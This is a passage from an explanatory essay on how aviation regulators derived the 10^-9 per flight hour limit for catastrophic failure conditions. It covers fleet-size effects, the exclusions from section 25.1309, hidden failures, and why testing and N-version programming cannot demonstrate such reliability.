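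If a modern airliner had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, their combined probability would be 3 × 10^-7 per hour, three times the intended total. With 500 conditions it would be 5 × 10^-7, half the derivation's starting rate for serious accidents from all causes. To keep the total at 10^-7, the regulator would have to tighten the limit to about 3.3 × 10^-10 for 300 conditions or 2 × 10^-10 for 500.

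The usual reply is that most conditions are well below the limit. If 30 of the 300 were at 10^-9 and the other 270 were at 10^-11, the total would be about 3.3 × 10^-8, a third of the budget. This may well be true of many real aircraft, but confirming it would require adding up the probabilities of all the conditions, which regulators introduced the separate limits to avoid. The 10^-7 total is therefore the starting point of the argument, and a manufacturer can meet every individual limit without showing that its aircraft meets the total.

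### Equal shares

Regulators didn't know how many conditions an aircraft would have or which would be hardest to control, so equal division was the simplest choice. Under the resulting limit, as MathPages expresses it, each condition may have no more than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe over ten million flight hours.

Equal shares are not the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, because they don't allow for differences in cost as Lundberg's unequal shares would have. Suppose one failure condition has a probability of 5 × 10^-9 and four others are at 10^-9 each, for a total of 9 × 10^-9. An expensive extra hydraulic system would bring the first down to 10^-9 and the total to 5 × 10^-9. Cheap changes that brought each of the other four down to 10^-10 would reduce the total to 5.4 × 10^-9, which is almost as low. Under equal shares, the manufacturer gets no credit for the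 cheap changes and has to make the expensive one.

Regulators departed from equal shares for helicopter rotors and transmissions. According to Wilson, they wanted helicopters to meet the same targets as aeroplanes, but recognised that these systems could not with the technology available. They allowed each failure condition in these systems a probability of 10^-8, ten times the usual limit. Ten such conditions would use up an airliner's entire budget of 10^-7. The British requirements therefore accepted a combined probability of between 10^-7 and 10^-6 for rotor and transmission failures.

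A more serious difficulty is that the derivation divides the whole budget among conditions that engineers can identify. Unlike Lundberg's method, the British calculation reserves nothing for causes that nobody could foresee. It also leaves out catastrophic single failures, which a separate rule forbids. But the accidents behind the 10 per cent presumably included some caused by single failures and design mistakes. Any such accidents that still occur are in addition to the 10^-7 budget.

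The missing reserve for unforeseen causes matters more as calculated probabilities fall. Koopman observes that at some point the conditions nobody anticipated are likely to become the main problem. If unforeseen causes produce one accident in ten million hours, reducing the probability of each of 100 calculated conditions from 10^-9 to 10^-10 per hour lowers the combined risk from 2 × 10^-7 to 1.1 × 10^-7. Another tenfold reduction in each condition lowers it only to 1.01 × 10^-7.

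### Lloyd and Tye's check against the life of a fleet

E. Lloyd and W. Tye tested the number differently in *Systematic Safety* (Civil Aviation Authority, 1982). They asked whether it matched the intention that catastrophic system failures should "virtually never" occur in the life of a fleet. The book is long out of print, but Ladkin (2024) quotes the passage in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*.

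Lloyd and Tye assumed that a safety assessment might identify as many as 100 catastrophic effects, each with a probability of 10^-9 per hour, for a total of 10^-7 per hour. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 300,000 hours a year and about 10^7 hours in 33 years. At 10^-7 per hour, one catastrophe of some kind might be expected in that time. They judged this to be close to "virtually never".

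That is a generous description of the total, because if events occur at random and the expected number is one, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. For any single condition, the expected number is 0.01, and the chance that it ever occurs in the fleet is about 1 per cent. The regulations apply the term "extremely improbable" to each condition separately, so the number fits that term well for a fleet of this size.

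Lloyd and Tye started with 10^-9 and worked out what it would mean for a fleet. Rushby reverses the calculation. He starts with 10^7 fleet hours and 100 potentially catastrophic failures, and asks how probable each may be if none is expected to occur in the life of the fleet. In Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, this appears alongside the accident-rate argument as an alternative explanation of the 10^-9. In general terms:

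limit for each condition = number of events tolerated ÷ (fleet hours × number of conditions) = 1 ÷ (10^7 × 100) = 10^-9 per flight hour

Strictly, this budget allows one expected event across all the conditions, so "none expected" is a little too strong.

The agreement between the two methods depends on the size of the fleet. Both assume 100 conditions. The accident-rate method allows one system accident in ten million hours because that was the estimated past rate. The fleet-life method allows one accident in the life of the fleet, which is also ten million hours when the fleet has 100 aircraft. With 1,000 aircraft, the fleet-life method would have given 10^-10, while the accident-rate method would still have given 10^-9.

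The JAA and the FAA both start their derivations of the target with the accident rate. Koopman supposed that somebody had originally worked it out from the number of aircraft of a popular type, their daily flying hours and their working lives, but the regulators' accounts do not support this. Lloyd and Tye's calculation makes more sense as a check on a number that British regulators had already adopted.

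### Fleets of thousands

Many modern fleets are much larger than 100 aircraft. Ladkin gives figures of 434 Boeing 747s and 1,115 Boeing 787s in service, and between 11,000 and 12,000 Boeing 737s delivered, with similar numbers for the Airbus A320. The table shows Lloyd and Tye's calculation for larger fleets, still with 3,000 hours a year and a life of 33 years, and with every condition assumed to be exactly at the 10^-9 limit.

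| Aircraft in the fleet | Flight hours in 33 years | Expected events from one condition | Expected events from 100 conditions | Limit per condition that would keep the total to one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^7 | 0.01 | 1 | 10^-9 |
| 434 | 4.3 × 10^7 | 0.04 | 4 | 2.3 × 10^-10 |
| 1,115 | 1.1 × 10^8 | 0.11 | 11 | 9 × 10^-11 |
| 10,000 | 10^9 | 1 | 100 | 10^-11 |

A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flies 3 × 10^7 hours a year. Each condition at the limit would cause about one event in 33 years, and 100 such conditions would cause about three a year. No one could reasonably describe a condition with a 63 per cent chance of occurring as "not anticipated to occur" in the life of the type. Koopman estimates that the limit may be 10 to 100 times too permissive if the aim is never to have such a failure on any aircraft of one type. The table supports his estimate. Keeping the total to one event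 would require a limit about 10 times stricter for a fleet of 1,000 and about 100 times stricter for a fleet of 10,000.

These are upper limits. As with the total for a single aircraft, the expected number of events is lower if most conditions have probabilities well below 10^-9. Also, 10,000 aircraft with the same name may not have the same systems. Boeing has built the 737 in several generations since the 1960s, and a failure condition in the flight controls of one generation may not exist in another. Some of the aircraft delivered have also left service. But Rushby notes that modern airliners fly more hours each year and stay in service longer than the calculation assumes, which would increase the expected number.

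The FAA has some protection against the problem, because a calculated 10^-9 is not enough if experience shows that the failure condition can occur. In a large fleet, a first event would cast doubt on the calculation. But this protection depends on an event or a warning that somebody recognises, and for a catastrophic condition the first event may be a crash.

Whether the limit should be stricter for aircraft types with larger fleets depends on its purpose. If the aim is to protect the individual traveller, which the accident-rate derivation serves, fleet size is irrelevant, because a passenger on one of 10,000 aircraft runs the same risk per hour as a passenger on one of 100. If the aim is to prevent a particular kind of disaster from ever happening, as the wording of the rule implies, the limit should tighten as the fleet grows. The fleet-life calculation serves this aim. Regulators have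 kept both the number and the wording, which agree well for a fleet of a hundred aircraft, tolerably for a thousand and badly for ten thousand.

### The same method for small aeroplanes

The FAA has also used the accident-rate method for small aeroplanes, with different inputs. Its *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) starts with single-engine aeroplanes weighing less than 6,000 pounds (about 2.7 tonnes). In small private aircraft, potentially catastrophic failures had mostly involved the main flight instruments during flight in cloud or poor visibility. The agency therefore used the rate of fatal accidents in restricted visibility, about one per 10,000 flight hours, or 10^-4.

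It again attributed about 10 per cent of these accidents to the aircraft's systems, this time citing accident databases. That gives a total of 10^-5 per hour for new designs. The FAA then assumed, from past service history, that such an aeroplane has about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing the total equally among them allows 10^-6 per hour each, a thousand times the limit for airliners. The higher accident rate accounts for a factor of a hundred and the smaller number of conditions for a factor of ten. Only the accident rate raises the total risk, because having fewer conditions just gives each one a larger share of the total.

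The limit becomes stricter for larger and more capable aircraft. The circular divides small aeroplanes into four classes, with limits for catastrophic conditions of 10^-6, 10^-7, 10^-8 and 10^-9. The strictest applies to commuter aeroplanes, the small aircraft closest to airliners. The FAA works through the derivation only for the first class. It says the limits are stricter for aeroplanes above 6,000 pounds because those aeroplanes have a lower rate of fatal accidents.

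All four classes use the phrase "extremely improbable", but its meaning differs between them. For commuter aeroplanes it means the same as for airliners. For the lighter classes, the FAA accepts that the likelihood may be greater. A failure condition with a probability of 10^-6 per flight hour would be expected ten times in a fleet that flies ten million hours. For these aircraft, the past accident rate determines the number that "extremely improbable" stands for.

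In this circular, the FAA also says that an aeroplane with considerably more than ten catastrophic conditions, higher performance and many complex systems may need lower probabilities than its class would otherwise require. The original airliner derivation has no such provision.

The next table applies the accident-rate formula to several sets of inputs. In each airliner row after the first, only one input differs from the regulators' values.

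| Case | Serious or fatal accidents per hour | Systems' share | Catastrophic conditions | Limit for each condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners, as the regulators derived it | 10^-6 | 10% | 100 | 10^-9 |
| Vincent's rate for the 1970s | 4 × 10^-6 | 10% | 100 | 4 × 10^-9 |
| ICAO rate for 2002 | 7 × 10^-7 | 10% | 100 | 7 × 10^-10 |
| Larger share for systems | 10^-6 | 30% | 100 | 3 × 10^-9 |
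| More conditions | 10^-6 | 10% | 300 | 3.3 × 10^-10 |
| Light single-engine aeroplanes | 10^-4 | 10% | 10 | 10^-6 |

No single change to the airliner inputs moves the limit by a factor of ten, but the changes can compound. Vincent's accident rate combined with a 30 per cent share gives 1.2 × 10^-8. The 2002 rate combined with 300 conditions gives 2.3 × 10^-10. A regulator who followed the same argument with other defensible estimates could therefore have chosen 10^-8 or, by counting more conditions, a limit much closer to 10^-10.

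## What the number covers and what it leaves out

The 10^-9 limit covers only some of the ways an airliner's equipment can cause a disaster. The FAA's 2024 circular restricts its probability figures to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. Its instructions for the calculation show that these are random failures whose rate engineers can estimate, such as a pump seizing or a sensor going dead, though the circular does not define the phrase.

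Many parts fail more often when they are new, because of manufacturing defects, and again when they wear out. The FAA asks for the roughly constant failure rate in between, taken where possible from the service history of similar parts in similar conditions. If a type of pump has failed 40 times in two million hours, its rate is 2 × 10^-5 per hour. For parts that wear out, the manufacturer can schedule replacement before the rate climbs. The calculated probability therefore holds only if airlines maintain the aircraft as planned. It also depends on the factory following the approved design and crews following the approved procedures.

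The FAA defines an error as a mistake in specifying, designing, building, flying or maintaining the aircraft. An error may cause a failure but does not count as one. Engineers can't look up how often errors occur per hour, as they can for failures. A mistake in a wiring diagram, for example, is present on every aircraft from its first flight.

The calculation includes some outside events. The manufacturer normally has to assume a probability of 1 for conditions the aircraft is designed to meet, such as flying on instruments. The FAA supplies figures for rarer events, including 4 × 10^-8 per flight for a fire in a cargo compartment. The analysis excludes sabotage and other intentional acts.

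### Single failures

Suppose one valve could cause a crash by jamming open, and its maker calculates the probability as 10^-12 per hour. This is a thousand times below the limit, but the design still isn't allowed because a separate rule bans catastrophic single failures. The designer has to add a second valve or limit the damage the first can do.

The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. Two pumps on one power supply both fail when the supply does, so their failures count as one. A software counter could shut down all four generator control units on the Boeing 787, which would also be a single failure under this definition.

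A manufacturer may ask the FAA to agree that a particular failure will never happen, but the FAA forbids the use of probabilistic methods to make that judgement. The conclusion must be one that any knowledgeable and experienced person would reach. In 1988 the FAA wrote that a clean service record, however extensive, "can never be enough".

When the FAA consulted on its 2024 rule, Bombardier, Airbus and Canada's regulator asked it to exclude extremely improbable single failures from a related section, which covers systems that affect an aircraft's structural loads. Boeing agreed with the FAA that single failures should count regardless of probability. The FAA kept all single failures in the section, partly because it had determined that excluding the extremely improbable ones would reduce safety.

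Regulators trust a calculated 10^-9 for two failures together but not for one. The objectors could fairly question this, but the agency has the better argument. If two independent failures have probabilities of 10^-4 and 10^-5, engineers can observe each of them in service and multiply their probabilities, whereas a single failure at 10^-9 is too rare to observe. A second line of defence also still helps if the estimate for the first was badly wrong.

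The ban on catastrophic single failures was missing from the text of section 25.1309 for more than 50 years. The FAA says it removed the ban inadvertently in 1970, although manufacturers continued to follow it. The agency made the ban explicit for flight controls in 1970 and for engine installations in 1977, and the 2024 rule restored it for systems in general.

The ban is part of fail-safe design, for which the FAA lists eleven techniques. They include backup systems, physical separation, failure warnings and limits on the damage a failure can do. One technique is seldom enough. A backup hydraulic system is of little use if a burst pipe in the main system can damage it, or if it has already failed without anyone noticing.

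The 2024 rule gives probability a larger role for thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. Under the earlier rule, a manufacturer had to show that the aircraft would stay controllable if a reverser deployed in flight. It may now show instead that such a deployment meets the requirements for a catastrophic failure condition. The FAA had already accepted this approach for many models through individual findings.

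A consultancy objected, citing three recent incidents, but the FAA replied that no thrust reverser had deployed in any of them. The FAA also reported that one did deploy in flight on a FedEx MD-11 in June 2023, after the comment period closed. The manufacturer had shown that the MD-11 was controllable after such a deployment in some flight conditions and relied on a reliability analysis for the rest. Unlike a reliability analysis, showing that an aircraft is controllable protects the people on board even if the estimated probability of deployment is wrong. The ban on catastrophic single failures still applies when a manufacturer relies on a reliability analysis.

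### Exclusions

Section 25.1309 excludes some dangerous events, which other rules cover. The table lists the main exclusions and the reasons given in the FAA's circular and 2024 rule. It also lists software errors, which the probability calculation omits even though the section applies to systems that contain software.

| Left out | Reason | What applies instead |
|---|---|---|
| Basic structure, such as the wings and fuselage | Structure has its own requirements | Rules on strength, fatigue and tolerance of damage |
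| Engine rotor fragments that escape the casing | Other rules already address them | Rules on engines and their installation |
| Debris from a broken propeller | Other rules already address it | Rules on propellers and their installation |
| Jammed flight controls | Estimating a probability is impractical | The designer must assume that a jam happens |
| Single brake failures that lengthen the landing roll | Circumstances vary too much to determine how often they occur | A limit on the effect: the stopping distance may at most double |
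| Emergency lighting and some evacuation equipment | Evacuations vary too much | Required design features or reliability demonstrations |
| Software errors | Nobody can assess how many remain, or of what kind | Controls on how the software is developed |

A control jams when something physically fixes it in position. The FAA's rule requires the designer to assume a jam at any position the control normally reaches and at almost any point in the flight. The aircraft must still be able to fly on and land. After a jam, the combined probability of further failures that could prevent continued flight and landing must be no more than 1 in 1,000. The only time exempted is just before touchdown, and only if the manufacturer has reduced the risk as far as practical. The FAA had proposed requiring proof that such a late jam was extremely improbable, but it accepted the industry's objection to tying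 the exception to a numerical estimate.

The exclusion for structure does not cover every structural part. A metal fitting inside a flight control system generally has to meet the single-failure rule as well as the fatigue rules because, as the FAA points out, it could break for a reason other than fatigue. Similarly, section 25.1309 applies to the system that warns the pilot of a stall, though not to how the aircraft behaves when it stalls.

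Software is the most important omission for modern aircraft. If losing a flight control computer would be catastrophic, the loss must be extremely improbable, like any other catastrophic failure condition. But in 1988 the FAA judged it "not feasible" to assess the number or kinds of errors that remain in software after development and testing. Engineers therefore include the failure rate of the computer's hardware in the calculation but leave out software errors. A result of 10^-9 for such a system is the probability of a catastrophic combination of hardware failures, assuming the software is correct.

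In most of these cases the agency replaces the probability limit with a different requirement, which may be stricter. For example, a requirement to assume that a control will jam is stricter than a requirement to show by calculation that it probably won't.

### Pilots and mechanics

Many failures are survivable only if the crew responds correctly. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability that a pilot or mechanic makes a mistake, so it uses a pass-or-fail judgement. The manufacturer must verify that the aircraft gives the necessary warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists review these assumptions, in a simulator if necessary. If a response passes, the manufacturer can assume in its analysis that it is done correctly; otherwise it has to change the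 task or the system.

Assuming that the pilot responds correctly can greatly change the result. Suppose that a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and is catastrophic unless the pilot counteracts it. If one pilot in 1,000 failed to do so, catastrophes from this cause would occur 10^-8 times per flight hour, ten times the limit. An analysis that gives the pilot full credit leaves these catastrophes out. The agency's caution about the data is reasonable, since a pilot's chance of error depends on fatigue, training and whatever else is going wrong. But assuming a correct response is the most optimistic choice, and the only safeguard is the judgement about whether that response is realistic.

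In 2020 Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond. The FAA implemented this in its 2024 circular, where it also asks manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all.

Engineers also consider foreseeable maintenance mistakes without assigning them a probability, including any single mistake that could disable several supposedly independent parts. For flight controls, the FAA requires parts to be designed to minimise the chance of incorrect assembly. The manufacturer may rely on permanent markings only where a design solution is impractical.

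### How much weight the number carries

These omissions explain why the FAA says that its values are not accident-rate goals and that meeting them may not be enough. An accident-rate goal would have to include pilots, weather, structure and software. For a very simple and conventional installation, the FAA may accept engineering judgement alone as showing that a failure condition is extremely improbable, based on the backups, their independence and the technology's reliability record.

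The FAA allows its factor of three because data on component failures are imprecise. For major failure conditions, whose limit is 10^-5, the tolerance is a factor of two. The true probability can also be higher than the calculated one. If a result of 3 × 10^-9 could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true value might be anywhere from 10^-9 to 9 × 10^-9. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to handle uncertainty conservatively, or to show that it does not affect the conclusion. A manufacturer that used optimistic failure rates and also relied on the tolerance could meet the numerical limit without following this guidance.

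### Averages and flight hours

Engineers calculate the average by dividing the probability of a failure condition on a typical flight by the average flight length in hours. This works well for a component that can fail at any time. Such a component is about five times as likely to fail on a ten-hour flight as on a two-hour one, so the hourly figure is about the same for both.

When a hazard arises once per flight, like the early-flight risk in the MathPages example, its average probability per hour depends on the length of the flight. The table shows this for a landing-system fault with a probability of 8 × 10^-9 at each landing, on two aircraft that differ only in flight length.

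| | Two-hour flights | Ten-hour flights |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at each landing | 8 × 10^-9 | 8 × 10^-9 |
| Average per flight hour | 4 × 10^-9 | 8 × 10^-10 |
| Landings in ten million flight hours | 5 million | 1 million |
| Expected events in ten million flight hours | 0.04 | 0.008 |

By the ordinary average, the system fails the requirement on the short-haul aircraft, even with the factor of three, and passes on the long-haul one. Yet the equipment is the same on both aircraft, and so is a passenger's risk at each landing.

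The FAA's 2024 circular does not allow this kind of averaging for hazards confined to one phase of flight. The manufacturer applies the limit to each flight, dividing the probability of failure per flight by one hour whatever the flight's real length. The landing fault comes to 8 × 10^-9 on both aircraft and exceeds the limit on both. The resulting limit of 10^-9 per landing for one failure condition is a hundredth of Britain's 1961 target for automatic landing, although that target covered all fatal accidents during the manoeuvre.

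In 1988 the FAA told manufacturers to base the acceptable probability on the actual duration of the operation. Taken literally, this would set a limit of about 8 × 10^-11 for a five-minute landing, twelve times stricter than 10^-9. The 2024 method is more lenient than that literal reading, but it is much clearer and does not depend on when engineers consider a landing to begin.

An average flight can also be a poor model of a long one. A slow leak that is harmless after three hours may be critical after nine, so the FAA requires a better model in such cases. For extended operations far from a diversion airport, the manufacturer must use the longest flight, including the longest diversion.

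### Hidden failures

Averaging over a fleet can conceal a few very dangerous flights. Suppose a backup can fail without the crew knowing, and the aircraft will crash if the main system then fails too. If the backup has already failed on one flight in a million, and the main system fails once in 1,000 hours, the average probability of a crash is 10^-6 × 10^-3 = 10^-9 per hour, which meets the limit. But on a flight where the backup has already failed, the risk is 1 in 1,000 per hour, a million times the average.

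Such a flight also defeats the purpose of the single-failure rule, because the aircraft is one failure away from a catastrophe. The FAA acknowledged that its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with this weakness. Its 2024 rule deals with the problem in two paragraphs.

Paragraph (b)(4) covers latent failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The manufacturer must eliminate them as far as practical, for example by adding a monitor that detects the failure and alerts the crew. If that isn't practical, the manufacturer must minimise how long the failure can stay hidden. The requirement does not apply if the system would meet its ordinary limits even assuming the hidden failure is present.

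The FAA had proposed a limit of 1/1000 on the probability of each such hidden failure between inspections. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even when a catastrophe required three, four or more other failures as well. The agency moved the figure to its guidance. Under the FAA's circular, a manufacturer can comply by keeping the product of the failure rate and the time between checks at or below 1/1000, or by ensuring that the failure stays hidden for no more than one flight. The agency accepts longer intervals where frequent checks would mean complicated work at the airport gate and a higher risk of maintenance mistakes.

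Paragraph (b)(5) applies when two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must first show that adding further protection is impractical. Two limits apply in addition to 10^-9. With the hidden failure present, the remaining risk of catastrophe must be remote, on the order of 10^-5 per hour or less. The combined probability of the hidden failures that could pair with any one active failure must not exceed 1/1000. The next table applies these limits to one hidden failure and one active failure.

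| Probability that the hidden failure is present | Risk per hour once it is present | Average per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 10^-3 | 10^-9 | Fails: remaining risk too high |
| 10^-4 | 10^-5 | 10^-9 | Passes |
| 10^-3 | 10^-6 | 10^-9 | Passes |
| 10^-2 | 10^-7 | 10^-9 | Fails: hidden failure too likely |
| 10^-3 | 10^-5 | 10^-8 | Fails: average too high |

The first four designs have the same average, so before 2024 the average alone would not have distinguished between them. The rule still permits a flight with a risk of about 10^-5 per hour, ten thousand times the average limit, if such flights are rare.

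A worked example in the FAA's circular shows how much the new limits add. In it, seven combinations of failures lead to the same catastrophic condition on a 2.5-hour flight. Their probabilities total about 2.2 × 10^-9 per flight, or 9 × 10^-10 per hour, which meets the 10^-9 limit, but three of the seven combinations fail paragraph (b)(5).

In one of them, a part with a hidden failure rate of 4 × 10^-6 per hour is checked every 1,000 hours, which gives a 4 in 1,000 probability that it has failed unnoticed. Checking it every 250 hours would bring that down to the limit. In the other two, the same hidden failure leaves the aircraft exposed to either of two active failures, which have a combined rate of 3 × 10^-5 per hour. More frequent checks would not fix this, because they would reduce the number of flights made with the hidden failure but not the risk on each one. The manufacturer would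 have to use more reliable parts or add another layer of protection.

The same example shows a gap in paragraph (b)(5), which covers only pairs of failures. One combination consists of two hidden failures and one active failure, so the paragraph does not apply. Once both hidden failures are present, the remaining risk is 2 × 10^-5 per hour, twice the nominal limit for a pair. Such flights should be very rare, since the chance that both are present is at most about 2 in a million. Paragraph (b)(4) also still requires the manufacturer to minimise each hidden failure.

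The FAA's new limits apply to new types and to some significant changes to existing ones. EASA adopted similar criteria in January 2020. An airliner certified before then may have a combination of failures that meets the average limit but would not pass today.

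## Why tests could not demonstrate the number

Engineers calculate a figure such as 10^-9 by combining the failure rates of separate parts. Running the complete system and counting its failures would be a more direct check. For failures this rare, however, the test would outlast any aircraft programme, and the usual ways of shortening a test do not shorten it enough.

### Three billion hours without a failure

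If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(-λT). This falls to about 5 per cent when λT is 3. A system with a failure rate above 3/T would therefore have less than one chance in twenty of getting through T hours without a failure. Statisticians call 3/T the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the rate:

upper bound on failure rate = 3 ÷ failure-free hours

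To bring the bound down to 10^-9 per hour, the system must run for 3 × 10^9 hours without failing. One unit would need about 340,000 years, and ten thousand units running day and night would need 34 years. A fleet of 1,000 airliners flies about 90 million hours in its working life, so the test would take the working lives of 33 such fleets. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) shows that the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6 for 99 per cent confidence.

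A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/T, so a manufacturer that left the design unchanged would need 4.7 × 10^9 hours in all, over half as many again. In practice, the manufacturer will correct the cause of a catastrophic failure, and the corrected system is not the one that accumulated the hours. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends treating a corrected program as new and counting only the failure-free time since the correction. Under that rule, a failure in the last month of a 34-year test would mean starting another 34-year test.

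A system that met the requirement could also easily fail the test. One with a true failure rate of exactly 10^-9 per hour has only a 5 per cent chance of running for 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a system would need to be about 28 times better than the requirement.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made the best-known calculation of this kind. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) calculates how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a probability of failure of 10^-9 on a ten-hour flight. This requirement comes to 10^-10 per hour, ten times stricter than the FAA's. Butler and Finelli repeated the calculation in a longer journal article, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*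 (1993). The table compares their results with the times from the confidence bound.

| Units on test | 95% confidence in 10^-9 per hour | 99% confidence in 10^-9 per hour | Butler and Finelli: expected wait for one failure at 10^-10 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342,000 years | 525,000 years | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 34,200 years | 52,500 years | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 3,420 years | 5,250 years | 11,415 years |
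| 10,000 | 34 years | 53 years | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli point out that a single failure gives a very unreliable estimate of the rate, so a proper test would last longer still. They also note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Running the tests faster than real time helps only some systems. The expected test time depends on how many inputs the system handles during a flight and how long each one takes to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs about 16 months of testing, and one that receives an input every hour needs 32 years. A digital flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, a rate the designer cannot lower to make testing easier, so the time goes back to 1.14 million years.

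Tests can demonstrate much less demanding targets. Littlewood calculates that about 46,000 demands without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers carried out a test of this size on software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Such a protection system only has to act when something else goes wrong, whereas flight controls work throughout the flight.

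### Finding and correcting faults

Programmers usually fix each fault they find and keep testing, so a program tends to become more reliable during development. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and predicts the failure rate of the latest version. If engineers could trust the curve at very low failure rates, they would not have to wait for billions of failure-free hours.

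Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs at the first recorded stage and on 0.08 per cent at the sixth. The fitted line implied that each correction cut the probability of failure by a factor of about four. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in a ten-hour flight, so a target of 10^-9 per flight means failing on fewer than about 3 in 10^15 inputs. According to the model, the programmers would reach that level after removing 23 faults. Finding the 23rd would take about 10^14 inputs, or 340,000 years at normal speed. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

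They also tried a much easier case, a system that receives one input a minute and that testers can run a thousand times faster than in service. Finding the last fault would still take between 19 and 66 years. These estimates are optimistic about the models because they assume that a line fitted to a few points stays straight while the probability of failure falls by a further factor of more than a hundred billion.

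Debugging a real program also brings smaller gains in reliability as it continues. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control program. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, its estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, nearly twelve times as long, the estimate was 1,054 seconds, less than four times as high.

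This happens because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause them. In data from some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running. That is a rate of about 2 × 10^-8 per hour, so if one such fault in a flight control system had a catastrophic effect, it would exceed the limit more than twentyfold.

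Growth models are also weak, even for modest targets, because most assume that corrections work or average out the ones that don't. A correction can introduce a fault worse than the one it was meant to fix, and the earlier record contains no information about the new fault, so Littlewood would restart the count after a correction.

### Several programs in place of one

Designers make very reliable hardware by duplicating less reliable parts, as the 1960s engineers did with autopilots. N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Separate teams write programs from one specification, the computers run them together, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, testers need only measure each version's failure rate, which is high enough to observe, and can then calculate the system's failure rate.

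Butler and Finelli consider three versions, each of which gives a wrong answer once in a million executions. If the versions are independent, two or more will be wrong together about three times in 10^12 executions. At one execution a second, that is a failure rate of 10^-8 per hour. If they are not independent, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10^-2 per hour, which is a million times worse than the calculated figure, so almost all of the claimed reliability comes from assuming independence.

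For hardware, the assumption has some physical basis, because engineers can put components in separate boxes with separate power supplies and shield them from interference. But programming mistakes come from human reasoning, and two people working apart can misunderstand the same thing.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in an experiment published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program was accepted for the experiment only after passing 200 random tests, and each program was given a different set so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all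 27 programs on the same million test cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

The programs were good individually. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases, and the worst failed 9,656 times. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reanalyses the data, gives an expected figure of about 127 for independent programs with the same individual failure rates. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

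Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. In the early analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so habits learned from the same teachers could not alone explain the faults.

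The programmers were students and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson defended using students, many of whom had worked professionally, and noted that the most experienced real-time programmer had also made several of the shared mistakes. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless, and warned that their result might not apply to other programs.

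Littlewood and Strigini give a theoretical reason to expect something similar elsewhere. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so even programs written by entirely separate teams will tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each program independently fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Multiplying the two programs' rates predicts that both will fail together on one input in a million, but the true figure is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

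Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found a similar result in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI coding agents instead of students. They gave the agents the same specification and obtained 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, but with independent failures the average for a group would have been below one. Most of the possible groups of three had no failures, but by the 3/T rule a million tests without a failure show only that a group fails on no more than about three inputs in a million. At one input a second, that allows a failure about every hundred hours.

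Testing a more reliable set of programs would not settle whether they fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, the failure rate of a group of three would be about 3 × 10^-10 per hour. If they actually failed together at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, a test lasting 100 years would probably contain no joint failures. The testers might take that as evidence of independence, even though the system was hundreds of times less reliable than they had calculated. To rule this out, they would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

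An experiment can therefore disprove that fairly unreliable programs fail independently, but it cannot establish independence at 10^-9. Critics of the independence assumption face the same limit, because Knight and Leveson's experiment with students' programs does not show how strongly the failures of far better programs would be related. Butler and Finelli's argument does not require knowing this, because a manufacturer claiming 10^-9 has to supply the evidence.

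### What prior knowledge would have to supply

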